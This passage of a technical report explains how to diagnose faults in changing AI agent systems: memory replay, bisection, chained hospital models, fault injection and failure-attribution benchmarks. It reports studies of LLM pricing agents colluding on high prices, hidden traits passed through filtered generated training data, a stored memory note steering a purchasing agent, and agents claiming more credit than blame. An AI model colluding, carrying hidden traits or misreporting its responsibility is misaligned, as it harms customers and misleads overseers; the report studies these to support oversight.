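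The engineer has to decide how to remove the note, because if it is deleted from the memory store, the system may retrieve another record in its place, which could affect the purchase. A third set of replays, with a neutral note of the same length in the model's input, would show whether the original note's wording mattered. The engineer could also add the note to the March state. If the agent then starts to buy the cheapest goggles, the note can cause the fault without any of the later changes.

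### When two changes interact

The company can test other components in the same way, by restoring the March version of one while leaving everything else as it was in October. This works well if a single change caused the fault, but can fail badly if two changes interact.

Suppose the company moved its spending limit from the agent's fixed instructions to a memory entry, and later installed a new summariser that drops rules from memory. Either change is harmless alone, but together they cause the agent to overspend. In another case, the old note about cheap options and the stored goggles order are each enough to make the agent buy poor laboratory equipment. The table gives invented fault rates for both cases.

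| State | Rule moved (A), new summariser (B) | Old note (A), goggles order (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 2% | 2% |
| A only | 2% | 30% |
| B only | 2% | 30% |
| Both A and B | 30% | 30% |

In the first case, reversing either change lowers the fault rate by 28 points, so each appears to be responsible for the whole increase. In the second, reversing either one has no effect, so an engineer who tested them separately would conclude that neither was responsible.

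The engineer can detect this by testing all four states and calculating:

interaction = rate with both − rate with A only − rate with B only + rate with neither

The result is +28 points in the first case and −28 in the second, and would be zero if the effects added up. Shapley values would hide this difference, because they assign 14 points to each change in both cases. This matters because reversing one change is enough in the first case, but the company must remove both records in the second.

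Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Three changes give 8 states and ten give 1,024. If the company has recorded the order of the changes, an engineer can use *bisection*, a standard software method that needs fewer tests. The engineer tests the state halfway between the last version known to be good and the first known to be bad, then repeats this on whichever half contains the change from good to bad. At 400 memory updates a day, a month produces 12,000 versions, which bisection can search in about 14 steps. Because the agent's choices vary, each step needs enough runs to tell a good state from a bad one, and the search can go wrong if the fault comes and goes.

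Bisection finds the change after which the fault appeared, but that change may not be the whole cause. In the spending example, bisection would lead the engineer to the new summariser, and the engineer might never notice that an earlier change, which moved the rule, had made the fault possible.

### Cost, access and strength of evidence

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | What it can establish |
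|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | Answers from both versions | About 1,000 prompts for each version, plus a model to compare the answers | Differences that appear in response to those prompts |
| Comparing logits | Scores for all possible next tokens | Running both models on sample text | Words that the update made more likely |
| Activation differences | Parameters of both models | Running both models on about 10,000 short texts | The subject of narrow fine-tuning |
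| Crosscoder | Parameters of both models | Training a dictionary, on 100 million pairs of tokens in Jiralerspong and Bricken's case | Possible internal differences, which steering can confirm |
| Retraining without some examples | Training data and the means to retrain | Several training runs for each group of examples | Whether those examples caused a change |
| Removal or reversal, then replay | Saved states | Perhaps 100 runs for each altered state | Whether a component caused a change, given the rest of the state |

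The purchasing company cannot inspect its rented model's internals, so it can only compare answers and replay altered states. It should compare answers first, which may help it choose which component to reverse. If the fault persists in a frozen test marketplace after the company has reversed everything it controls, the supplier's model is the likely cause. To confirm this, the company would have to replay the orders with the March version before the supplier retires it. A cause spread across several agents would need a wider investigation.

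## Testing how connected systems change one another

A change to one system can cause a fault in another that belongs to somebody else. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, describes a hypothetical hospital with AI systems from four vendors. Each system has passed its own assessment, and each feeds others:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before an operation.
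- System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System C monitors patients on the ward and alerts staff when someone's condition worsens. It uses tight alarm limits for A's high-risk patients and looser ones for the rest, to spare staff false alarms.
- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from C's estimates.

A's vendor then recalibrates its model on a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor has a *predetermined change control plan*, which states what it may change and how it will test each change, so the update probably needs no new approval. System C does not change, but its performance may get worse because A's scores now differ from the ones C's vendor used to validate C.

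Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hospital operates on 10,000 patients a year and the update cuts the share above A's high-risk cut-off from 15% to 9%. Then 600 patients a year move to looser alarms. If 60 of them deteriorate, and C detects 90% of such cases with tight limits and 70% with loose ones, it will now catch 42 instead of 54. The hospital would also have fewer false alarms and might accept the 12 extra missed cases in exchange, but nobody there has made that decision.

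This can happen even if A's new scores are better than the old ones. C's vendor chose the loose limits for a low-risk group of 8,500 patients, of whom, say, 170 (2%) deteriorated. The group now has 9,100 patients, of whom 230 (2.5%) deteriorate, so it is riskier than the group the limits were chosen for.

### Errors passed down a chain

An error usually travels through connected systems in four steps:

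1. One system produces an output that is wrong, incomplete or on a different scale from before.
2. The next system accepts it because the format is valid.
3. That system makes a decision that is reasonable given what it received.
4. Later systems see only the decision, so they have no way to notice the original error.

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately dropped, delayed or damaged messages between language-model agents. They ran 100 tasks with three layouts of agents and three model configurations, for more than 29,000 runs in all. Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2% ended in a failed task. Among the failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. That share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing, because the receiving agent could still read the rest and carried on. Only about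 two thirds of the failures had complete records, so the true shares could be somewhat different.

Agents in a "flat" layout completed 53.0% of tasks despite the faults, compared with 3.3% in a sequential chain and 3.2% in a hierarchy. Almost all of this advantage appeared when the fault was in the last handover, where one agent passes its evidence to the agent that checks or decides. In the flat layout, the evidence could often reach the final agent by another path. For faults earlier in the process, the layouts differed by less than 0.7 percentage points. On a matched set of runs, switching to the flat layout fixed 19% to 27% of the failures, while switching to a different language model fixed at most 4.5%.

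For the hospital, this suggests giving C a second source for a patient's risk, such as the surgeon's own rating. This helps only if the same error doesn't affect both sources, and a surgeon's rating isn't independent if the surgeon has just read A's score. Zhou and colleagues also left out errors in the models' own reasoning. A's recalibrated scores would arrive complete and on time, so we can learn little from the study's failure rates about how often an update like this one causes harm.

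### Feedback through the data

A system's outputs can also alter the data it later learns from. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) named this *performative prediction*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) surveys the work since then. In one of its examples, a navigation app recommends a quiet road, which then fills with the drivers who followed the advice. In another, a bank charges higher interest to customers whom its model rates as risky, which makes them more likely to default.

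The same thing could happen in the hospital. Suppose that 20% of a group of frail patients would have complications under ordinary care. When A predicts a higher risk, staff take more care, and each percentage point of predicted risk prevents half a point of complications:

actual rate = 20% − 0.5 × predicted rate

A's first model learned from ordinary care and predicts that 20% of patients will have complications. Staff respond, and only 10% do. The vendor retrains on these results, so the next model predicts 10%. Staff relax, and the rate rises to 15%. Later models predict 15%, 12.5% and 13.75%, and the predictions settle at about 13.3%, where the predicted and actual rates are equal.

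This is a *performatively stable* point, where retraining on data collected while the model is in use gives the same model again. Retraining doesn't always reach such a point. If each percentage point of predicted risk prevented more than one percentage point of complications, the swings would grow instead of shrinking.

A stable model is easy to misread. The hospital would see accurate predictions and no drift, but 13.3% is the risk with extra care. If staff returned to ordinary care because of that figure, 20% of these patients would have complications. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a bank could account for the interest-rate effect by predicting default for a given rate. A's vendor could record how much care each patient received and predict the risk under ordinary care. It is harder to correct for people who deliberately change their data to get a better score.

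A stable model also isn't necessarily the one with the smallest error. The *performatively optimal* model has the lowest error on the data that its own use produces. In this example, if error means the average squared difference between prediction and outcome (0 or 1), the optimal model predicts a 22.5% risk when only 8.75% of patients have complications. Its error is 0.099, compared with 0.116 for the stable model. The overstated risk leads to more care, which makes complications rarer and therefore easier to predict. A vendor that searched for the lowest error after deployment could therefore end up with a model that overstates risk.

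### Systems that learn from one another

Suppose two shops use pricing software. The product costs them 10 euros, both charge 20, and each sells 50 a week for a profit of 500. One program tries a price of 18 for a week, sells 80 and earns 640. The other program then matches that price for three weeks, during which each shop sells 50 a week and earns 400 a week. Compared with staying at 20, the first shop has gained 140 and then lost 300. After a few such episodes, both programs have data showing that price cuts lose money, and both stay at 20, even though nobody told them to cooperate and they exchanged no messages.

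In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that pricing programs could learn to keep prices above the competitive level using Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-term value of each action by trial and error. Critics doubted that this mattered in practice because the programs needed long, costly training and competitors could easily exploit them. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found the same problem in GPT-4 agents, which don't have these drawbacks. Two agents set prices over 300 periods, each told to maximise long-term profit, and they quickly reached prices above the competitive level. With one version of the instructions, the two firms' total profit was close to what a monopolist would earn. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases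 sales.

Fish and colleagues also tested a possible cause by resetting the simulation to an earlier period and replacing an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. In a later version of the paper, they report that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

More recent work shows that high prices are not inevitable. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) first tested seven conventional learning methods in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. After 10 million periods, 25 of the 28 possible pairings ended near the competitive price. In the same market, language-model agents that saw the full price history and set a new price every period could keep prices high. But agents that saw only a summary of the history, and every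 25 periods chose a range of prices with a probability for each, moved towards the competitive price when they faced copies of themselves.

When Bichler and colleagues paired different kinds of language-model agent, one sometimes set a high price and the other stayed just below it, which kept both prices above cost. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) also reports that differences between agents generally weaken price coordination, but that a larger and a smaller model can settle into leader and follower roles. A shop could therefore change the prices in its market by altering how its agent summarises past sales, even if the model and instructions stay the same. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who checks only the model and instructions would miss this. These experiments all used simulated markets, so they don't show how often real shops' software behaves this way.

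Agents can also settle on shared habits. *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht, 2025) cites work by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli on how conventions and collective biases emerge in populations of language-model agents. In an invented example, purchasing and sales agents can write a delivery time as "5 days" or "1 week", and a deal goes through faster when both use the same form. At first each agent picks at random. If "1 week" happens to be slightly more common on the first day, agents that use it succeed more often and repeat it, until nearly all of them use it. Testing one new agent alone would show no preference for either form. The convention causes a problem if a buyer needs goods in five calendar days and the seller treats a week as five working days.

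### Traits passed on through generated data

Developers often train one model on text that another model wrote. They can filter this text for unwanted content, but the model that wrote it may still pass on a trait that the text never mentions. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, *subliminal learning*, in 2025. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for an animal, had it write lists of numbers, and removed anything that referred to the animal. A "student" model trained on the numbers often acquired the same preference.

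Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect between models that started from different random parameters. They also had a theoretical reason to expect this. When the student and teacher start from the same parameters, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs moves its parameters in a similar direction, which can also transfer other traits. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that a shared starting point is necessary.

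Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since shown in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that it isn't. They trained many pairs of small models and compared each student with control students whose teachers had no special preference. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control, and the typical size of the increase when it did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase in those students |
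|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared origin therefore makes the effect much stronger and more reliable, but the effect can still occur without one. The largest model in the main comparisons had about a billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind most commercial agents have.

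The effect may also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when it had the same standing instructions as during training, but in only 13% when it had none. They also found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters. Tang and colleagues did find the effect with full training, although in a much smaller model, so the disagreement is unresolved.

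Operators should record which model wrote any training data and whether it shares an origin with the model being trained. If the two share an origin, filtering the text is not enough, and operators should also test the trained model for the known faults of the model that wrote the data, using the same standing instructions as in live use.

### Correct explanations that miss the joint outcome

Suppose a patient deteriorates overnight and no alarm sounds. A scored the patient as it did because similar patients have recently had few complications. C didn't sound an alarm because the patient's heart rate stayed within the limit for low-risk patients. Both explanations can be completely accurate, but they don't explain why the hospital missed a patient it would have caught a year earlier.

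As with the parts of a single agent, the separate explanations don't add up to an explanation of the whole. Write a(x) for A's score for patient x, and c(x, a(x)) for C's alarm decision, which depends on both the patient and the score. An explanation of C takes A's score as given, so it leaves out the effect of A's update on the alarm:

c(x, new a(x)) − c(x, old a(x))

Nobody can calculate this from C alone, or from A alone. It requires both versions of A and a working copy of C.

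The problem is worse when systems adapt to each other. Each pricing program in the earlier example keeps its price at 20 because a cut would start a price war. That explanation is accurate, but it depends on how the other program would respond. If both had settled at 12, an equally accurate explanation might be that a higher price would lose customers to the other shop. To explain why the price is 20 and not 12, an investigator has to look at how the two programs interacted over time.

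In a position paper, Lee and colleagues argue that evaluators should measure individual agents, their interactions and the whole group, and should trace inside the models how one agent comes to copy another's harmful output. They don't test the proposal. The tracing would require access to every model's parameters, which separate owners are unlikely to grant one another.

### Declared ranges at each connection

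The easiest protection is for each vendor to declare which inputs its system was validated on, and for the operator to check them continuously. Declaring a minimum and a maximum is not enough, because A's scores lie between 0 and 100% both before and after the update and would pass the check. C's vendor should also declare the expected distribution of scores, such as "12% to 18% of patients above the cut-off".

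With about 833 operations a month, the hospital would expect 125 high-risk patients before the update and 75 after it. Chance alone would typically move the monthly number by about 10, so the change would be obvious within a month. The hospital can run this check without help from A's vendor because it only needs the scores that pass between the systems.

However, the check can't distinguish an update from a real change in the patients. It would also miss an update that moved 300 patients out of the high-risk group and 300 others into it, since the total would stay the same. By the time it raised an alarm, dozens of patients would already have had the wrong limits.

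### Joint tests after any member's update

To find the problem before patients are affected, the hospital could run a joint test before it accepts A's update:

1. Take the stored records of last year's 10,000 patients.
2. Score them with both the old and the new version of A.
3. Send each set of scores through the current versions of B, C and D.
4. List every patient for whom a downstream output changed, and ask clinicians to review a sample.

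This would identify the 600 patients who moved to looser alarms, and comparing C's alarms with the patients' records would show most of the missed deteriorations. The replay would miss some consequences because last year's staff acted on last year's alarms. If an alarm led to early treatment, the patient's record may look uneventful, and the replay can't show what would have happened without the alarm. It also leaves out feedback, such as D's earlier discharges changing the outcomes from which A's next version learns.

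The hospital is best placed to run the test because only it is connected to all four systems. But it needs advance notice of the update, a test copy of each system and the right to stay on A's old version while it tests. Schnurr finds that the AI Act contains few rules on how companies along the chain should tell one another about changes, so the hospital should put these conditions into its contracts. If a vendor refuses to supply a test copy, the hospital could run the new version of A alongside the old one for a few weeks and pass only the old scores on to C. It could then at least count how many patients would change groups.

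### Fault injection

A joint test covers an existing update, while *fault injection* shows how the connected systems would handle problems that haven't happened yet. In a test environment, the hospital could lower A's scores by a third, delay them by an hour, delete some, or swap two patients' scores, then check whether C or the staff detect the fault.

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for injecting faults into systems of language-model agents. A developer marks the points where agents exchange messages or call tools and models, runs a task normally, then runs it again with a chosen fault. The tool labels the fault in the trace, which makes it easy to compare the two runs. When investigating a real failure, a developer has to find the faulty step first.

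Seyedghorban and colleagues used the tool to delay a single message by one second in two systems. In a simple system with two agents, the whole task took 1.3 seconds longer on average. In ChatDev, where several agents design, write and test software together, it took 59 seconds longer on average. The median increase was 6.6 seconds, so a few very slow runs account for most of the average. Run times also vary without an added delay, and with five runs per task, some of the extra time may be due to chance.

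The built-in faults are mostly technical, such as lost or shortened messages, timeouts and malformed replies. The hospital's problem is more like a complete, well-formed message with a misleading number, a fault that testers would have to add themselves. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a set of 275 test runs that does include corrupted tool results. Fault injection covers only the faults that somebody thought of, and it shows how much damage each would do but not how likely it is.

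Whoever controls a connection can inject faults into it without seeing inside the systems at either end. The hospital could do this in its own test environment. The purchasing company could alter the messages its agent receives from sellers, but it would need a seller's consent to test how that seller's agent responds to faults.

### Simulation

Feedback and mutual adaptation develop over many rounds, so testers have to simulate those rounds to see them before deployment. The hospital could model how staff respond to A's scores, retrain A on the simulated outcomes and repeat this ten times to see whether the predictions settle. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the response well enough to simulate it can train a model without experimenting on the real world. However, it is difficult to know the response that well. If the hospital assumes that staff prevent 0.5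 points of complications for each point of predicted risk, but they actually prevent 0.2, the predictions will settle at 16.7% instead of 13.3%.

Simulations of other companies' agents are even less reliable. Bichler and colleagues found that an agent that prices competitively against a copy of itself may behave quite differently against another kind of agent. A shop should therefore test its pricing agent against several different opponents, not only a copy. It should also run each simulation many times, because a small early difference can decide which price or convention the agents settle on.

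Competing shops may take a legal risk if they exchange their pricing agents for a joint test. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm's advice not to disclose information about pricing algorithms, because regulators could treat disclosure as communication between competitors. A competition authority could run the test if it had the power to demand copies of the agents. An online marketplace could also offer a closed test environment where each shop connects its agent without showing it to the others. However, a marketplace that earns a percentage of every sale has little reason to look for high prices.

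## Finding which agent and which step caused a failure

When a conventional program fails, it often stops with an error message at the faulty line. A group of agents can carry on after a mistake and produce a wrong result many steps later, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out. *Failure attribution* means identifying the agent and the step that caused a multi-agent system to fail. Researchers score attribution methods by *agent accuracy*, the share of failed runs in which a method identifies the responsible agent, and *step accuracy*, the share in which it identifies the exact step.

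### What counts as the cause

Suppose the invented company replaces its purchasing agent with a team of five agents. An employee asks for fog-resistant goggles, but the ones that arrive fog up.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for 20 pairs of fog-resistant goggles for no more than 300 euros |
| 2 | Searcher | Finds listing A at 9 euros a pair and listing B at 12 euros |
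| 3 | Searcher | Describes both as fog-resistant, although A's coating costs extra |
| 4 | Comparer | Recommends A because it is cheaper |
| 5 | Checker | Confirms that the total of 180 euros is within budget |
| 6 | Buyer | Orders 20 pairs of A |
| 7 | Buyer | Records the seller's confirmation |
| 8 | Planner | Reports that the task is complete |

Most researchers use a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* An error is decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed, with all earlier steps unchanged and all later steps free to respond to the correction. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts:

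decisive step = the smallest t for which correcting step t makes the run succeed

If the searcher had described A correctly in step 3, the comparer would have recommended B, at a total of 240 euros. A better recommendation in step 4 would also have fixed the order, but step 3 came first, so the answer is the searcher at step 3.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule. If a later agent has the job of catching an error, they blame the step where that agent misses it, because the run was still recoverable until then. The decisive step is therefore 5 if the checker's job is to compare orders with the original listings, but still 3 if its job is only to check the budget. Investigators who agree on all the facts can blame different agents if they use different rules, so they should state which rule they used.

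### Five ways to search a trace

The simplest method is to give a language model the whole trace and ask which agent and which step caused the failure. The trace includes the run's outcome, but the model may pick step 6 because the wrong purchase is most visible there.

A second method reveals the trace one step at a time. After each step, the investigator asks the model whether that step contains the decisive error, and stops at the first "yes". This takes three questions if the model makes no mistakes. But the model has to judge step 2 before the later steps are revealed, so the search may stop too early.

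Binary search finds an error by repeatedly halving the range of steps that could contain it. In an eight-step trace, the first question is whether the error is in steps 1 to 4 or 5 to 8. If it is in steps 1 to 4, the next question is whether it is in steps 1 to 2 or 3 to 4, and a third question identifies the step. A trace with 128 steps would need only seven questions, but one wrong answer excludes the step with the error from the rest of the search.

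An investigator can also model how the error spreads by working backwards from the wrong goggles through the information each agent used. The buyer relied on the comparer's recommendation, which relied on the searcher's description. The listing was accurate, so the false claim first appears in step 3 and the later agents only passed it on. This method needs extra rules for omissions, because a skipped check leaves no text to follow.

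Replay directly tests whether an error caused the failure. An engineer restores the state before step 3, inserts a correct description and lets the other agents continue. Because the agents' choices vary between runs, the engineer should do this perhaps 20 times, then run another 20 replays with the wrong description left in place. If 19 of the corrected runs succeed but so do 8 of the uncorrected ones, the error made failure likely but not certain. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues for replay in its title. However, missing tool results and retired models can make a faithful replay impossible.

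The engineer also has to decide what counts as a correction. The order might have succeeded if the planner had told the searcher to quote each listing in full, but the planner's actual request was reasonable. If any improvement counted as a correction, the first step of almost every failed run could be "decisive".

### How accurate the methods are

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, the first benchmark for this task, with human annotations of failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Their best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for the step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) later reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did worse than random guessing at finding the step on the benchmark's shorter traces. GPT-4o scored between 15.9% and 17.8% with the first three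 methods described above, compared with 19.1% for random guessing.

Results improved considerably in 2026. Chen and colleagues gave an AI agent fuller traces to search and let it replay steps. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checked how each agent used the information it received. Liao and colleagues modelled how errors spread. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models with a simple prompt and then looked inside smaller ones. The last three studies used traces from Who&When, and *BLADE* added some from a successor.

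| Method | Failed runs | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of the full trace | 220 | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Search of the full trace, with replay | 220 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| BLADE, average of five sets | 1,228 | 66.8% | 57.6% |
| Error-propagation model, short traces | 126 | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Error-propagation model, long traces | 58 | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 with a simple prompt, short traces | About 63 | 66.7% | 50.8% |
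| Claude Opus 5 with a simple prompt, long traces | About 28 | 82.1% | 35.7% |

Accuracy depended heavily on what the records contained. Who&When contains what each agent wrote but not the full input it received. When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs and the description of the system from their own traces, step accuracy fell from 30% to 17%, and agent accuracy from 66% to 54%. A company that already saves the full input for each decision, as recommended earlier, has the information these methods need.

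Replay helped locate the correct step in only six more of the 220 runs. Chen and colleagues mostly replayed single steps, and they suggest that more systematic experiments could achieve more. Their main results are also for cases where the investigator knows the correct answer to the task. When the investigator did not know it, step accuracy was 26.1% without replay and 27.6% with replay.

BLADE first estimates which earlier steps each step relied on. It then checks whether the agent used that information faithfully, introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. In the invented trace, it should mark step 3 as a misreading of the listing and step 4 as a faithful use of a false claim. Finally, a model reads the whole trace with these findings and chooses a step. Its choices were on average 5.6 percentage points more accurate with the findings than without them. Guo and colleagues tested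 the parts separately on four sets. The map of which steps relied on which gave mixed results, and adding the checks on how agents used the information improved step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points over the map alone. The estimated cost for all 1,228 runs was about $1.90. The team tested the method with only one underlying model.

BLADE's average of 57.6% combines very different results. In runs of Magentic-One, a system in which a planner directs specialised agents, it found 80.9% of the errors that researchers had inserted but only 31.0% of those that arose naturally. The inserted errors come from Who&When Pro, the larger successor to the first benchmark. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the makers of Who&When Pro add an error to a successful run and keep the result only if the run then fails. This gives good evidence that the error caused the failure, but an artificial error may be easier to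 spot. The natural failures also tend to have longer traces.

Guo and colleagues also found that in 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs with inserted errors, a progress record revealed which step the benchmark's makers had altered. They removed this record before testing, but a method tested with the record left in could score well by using it instead of analyzing the failure. For a company investigating its own agents, the 31% figure is probably a better guide.

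The error-propagation model's headline lead of 3.45 points over the previous best method on long traces is also small, amounting to two runs out of 58. Its "counterfactual verification" uses a language model to predict what a correction would have done, without replaying the run. Liao and colleagues got their best results with GPT-4o. With three newer models, step accuracy was only 25% to 29% on long traces and about 40% on short ones. Opus 5 did about as well with a simple prompt as GPT-4o did with the whole procedure. The test sets differ, but better models seem to have contributed at least as much as more elaborate methods.

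Zheng and colleagues also tested whether models' activations contain information about the failing step that is missing from their answers. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of seven small models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) at the end of each step. On short traces, the classifiers found the failing step in 37% to 48% of runs, compared with 11% to 24% for the best prompt for each model. The researchers conclude that the activations do contain such information. However, only the classifiers learned from labelled examples, so some of the gap may reflect patterns in the benchmark, such as where its errors tend to occur.

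The team then strengthened the link between the parts of a model that focused on the failing step and the parts that wrote its answer. This made all seven models more accurate at identifying the failing step, without further training. The method requires access to a model's parameters, so a company that rents its model can't use it.

### Why the step is harder to find

A method that identifies the correct step also identifies the agent, but the reverse isn't true. Suppose a method always correctly identifies the searcher as the agent at fault but guesses at random which of the searcher's two steps was wrong. Its agent accuracy is 100% and its step accuracy is 50%. If the searcher had taken ten steps, step accuracy would drop to 10% with no change in agent accuracy.

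This helps explain the effect of trace length. The short traces in Who&When average 9 steps and the long ones 29. Opus 5 found the correct step less often in long traces but named the correct agent more often. Guo and colleagues saw a similar decline in step accuracy on Magentic-One runs with inserted errors, from 78.8% for traces with four to seven agent steps to 56.1% for longer ones.

The position of the error can also affect accuracy. When Chen and colleagues divided Magentic-One's traces into thirds, step accuracy was 8% for errors in the first third, 19% in the second and 52% in the last. A poor plan may look sensible until another agent tries to carry it out, while a failed download is obvious at once. Most of this system's failures began early, where the method was least accurate. The other two systems in the study did not show this pattern.

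### Failures with no single correct answer

Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that many failures have several reasonable explanations, so a benchmark with one correct answer will mark good answers as wrong. They had three experts independently review 289 runs and mark every step that helped to cause the failure. Only 16.2% of the marked steps were marked by all three experts, and 56.1% were marked by only one of the three. Some disagreements were about strategy: one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to solve the problem with code.

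In and colleagues then ranked the steps by how many experts had marked them, and scored the models' rankings from 0 to 1 on how well they matched. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the longer runs, where random rankings scored 0.13, and 0.79 on the shorter runs, where random rankings scored 0.31. The researchers conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse at this task than they are.

The evidence supports only part of this objection. The experts could mark any number of steps, so two people who agreed on the main error could still disagree about minor ones. The ranking score also gives partial credit, so it isn't comparable with step accuracy. In the study by Chen and colleagues, where experts had to choose one step and could see the full inputs, their initial agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replaying a run with a correction can settle some disputes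 by showing whether the run then succeeds, but it can't show which strategy the agents should have followed.

In and colleagues also found that three models from different families gave better rankings than one model asked three times (up to 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the best single model on longer runs). The purchasing company could handle disagreement by asking several models and first replaying the steps that most of them name.

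### Two errors that are each enough

Some failures have no decisive step, even when investigators agree on every fact. Suppose the planner in the invented trace also gave the wrong delivery address in step 1. Correcting only the address would get the laboratory goggles that fog up, and correcting only the description would send the right goggles to the wrong building. Each error is enough to make the order fail, so the failure is *overdetermined*. Because neither correction alone would prevent it, the definition by Zhang and colleagues identifies no decisive step.

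A Shapley division does give one. Let v be 1 if the order succeeds after a set of corrections and 0 if it fails:

- v(no corrections) = 0
- v(address only) = 0
- v(description only) = 0
- v(both) = 1

The share of the description is its average effect over the two possible orders of correction:

½ × [v(description only) − v(no corrections)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(address only)] = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½

The address also gets half. As with the interacting changes discussed earlier, equal shares don't show what the company needs to do. If the address was right but the checker should have compared the order with the listing, correcting either the description or the check would have saved the order. Each would again get half.

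A more useful report would list the smallest sets of corrections that would have saved the run. In the first case, the only such set contains both the address and the description. In the second, there are two sets of one correction each. Testing every combination of four suspected errors takes 16 batches of replays, so this approach is practical only after another method has produced a shortlist.

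Some benchmarks are made by adding one error to a successful run. Removing that error restores the successful run, so these benchmarks can't contain overdetermined failures, in which two or more errors would each have caused the failure alone. A high score on them is therefore no evidence that a method can handle such failures.

### Asking the agents

An investigator could also ask the agents who was responsible. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, studied such claims in a game, using 800 agents built on the language model Llama-3.3-70B. Instructions made some agents cautious, some neutral and some bold. The agents played first alone and then in pairs, choosing one of nine places to look for food. Places with more food had a higher risk of attack by a predator. Each pair went to the midpoint of its two choices and shared the result, and each agent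 then said how much of the credit or blame was its own. The researchers compared the agents with 764 people who had played the same game.

Both people and agents claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, though the difference was smaller for agents. People who gave more weight to their partner's results showed less of this bias. Among agents, this relationship was weaker, and it disappeared once the researchers controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were. An agent's claims about responsibility were therefore a very weak indicator of how much it compromised.

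The agents' claims were partly related to their behaviour, since they accepted more responsibility when they had made the riskier choice. After a success, this increase was about the same as in people, but after an attack, the increase in the blame they accepted was only about half as large as in people.

Okada and colleagues warn against relying on such reports for oversight. Their experiment tested one fairly old model in an artificial game, so it can't show how often agents would misreport an ordinary mistake. If the searcher blames the comparer for the goggles, an engineer can treat this as a hypothesis and test it by replay.

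### Tools for the people who make corrections

Most of this research measures whether a model can locate an error, but a person usually has to correct the system. Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners about making these corrections for *XAGEN*. One sometimes waited ten minutes for a run to finish before seeing whether a correction had worked. Another said nobody knew how to divide credit among three agents working in a loop.

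XAgen turns a log into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools. A language model evaluates each task's output against the task's goal and generates an explanation of its evaluation. Users can add their own comments, change the agents' instructions and run the system again.

Eight people from the researchers' organisation used XAgen to improve one faulty system, and raw logs with a commercial monitoring tool to improve another. One of the systems designed a web page, and the other wrote part of an academic paper. Participants rated XAgen higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction. They liked its flowchart best. They found the comments least useful, partly because each session lasted only 20 minutes.

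The study did not measure whether people found errors faster or corrected them properly. This matters because participants sometimes copied the judge's explanations into the agents' instructions. If the judge wrongly blamed the comparer for the goggles, a user might tell the comparer to avoid cheap products. The company would then pay more, and the searcher would keep misreading listings.

### Explaining a failure at the level of the group

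Correcting the searcher's description would fix one order. But if no agent is assigned to compare descriptions with listings, the next mistake may involve a size or a delivery date. The team buys goods based on unchecked summaries, which explains all these failures better than a separate decisive step for each. A similar explanation covers the overdetermined order, because no agent checked the address or the description.

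The philosopher Christian List argues that some groups are literally agents. In an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026), *Q&A*, he says an agent must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to interact with the environment to pursue them. A company can meet these conditions if it is suitably organised. A crowd moving through a public space is not an agent merely because it forms patterns that no individual intended.

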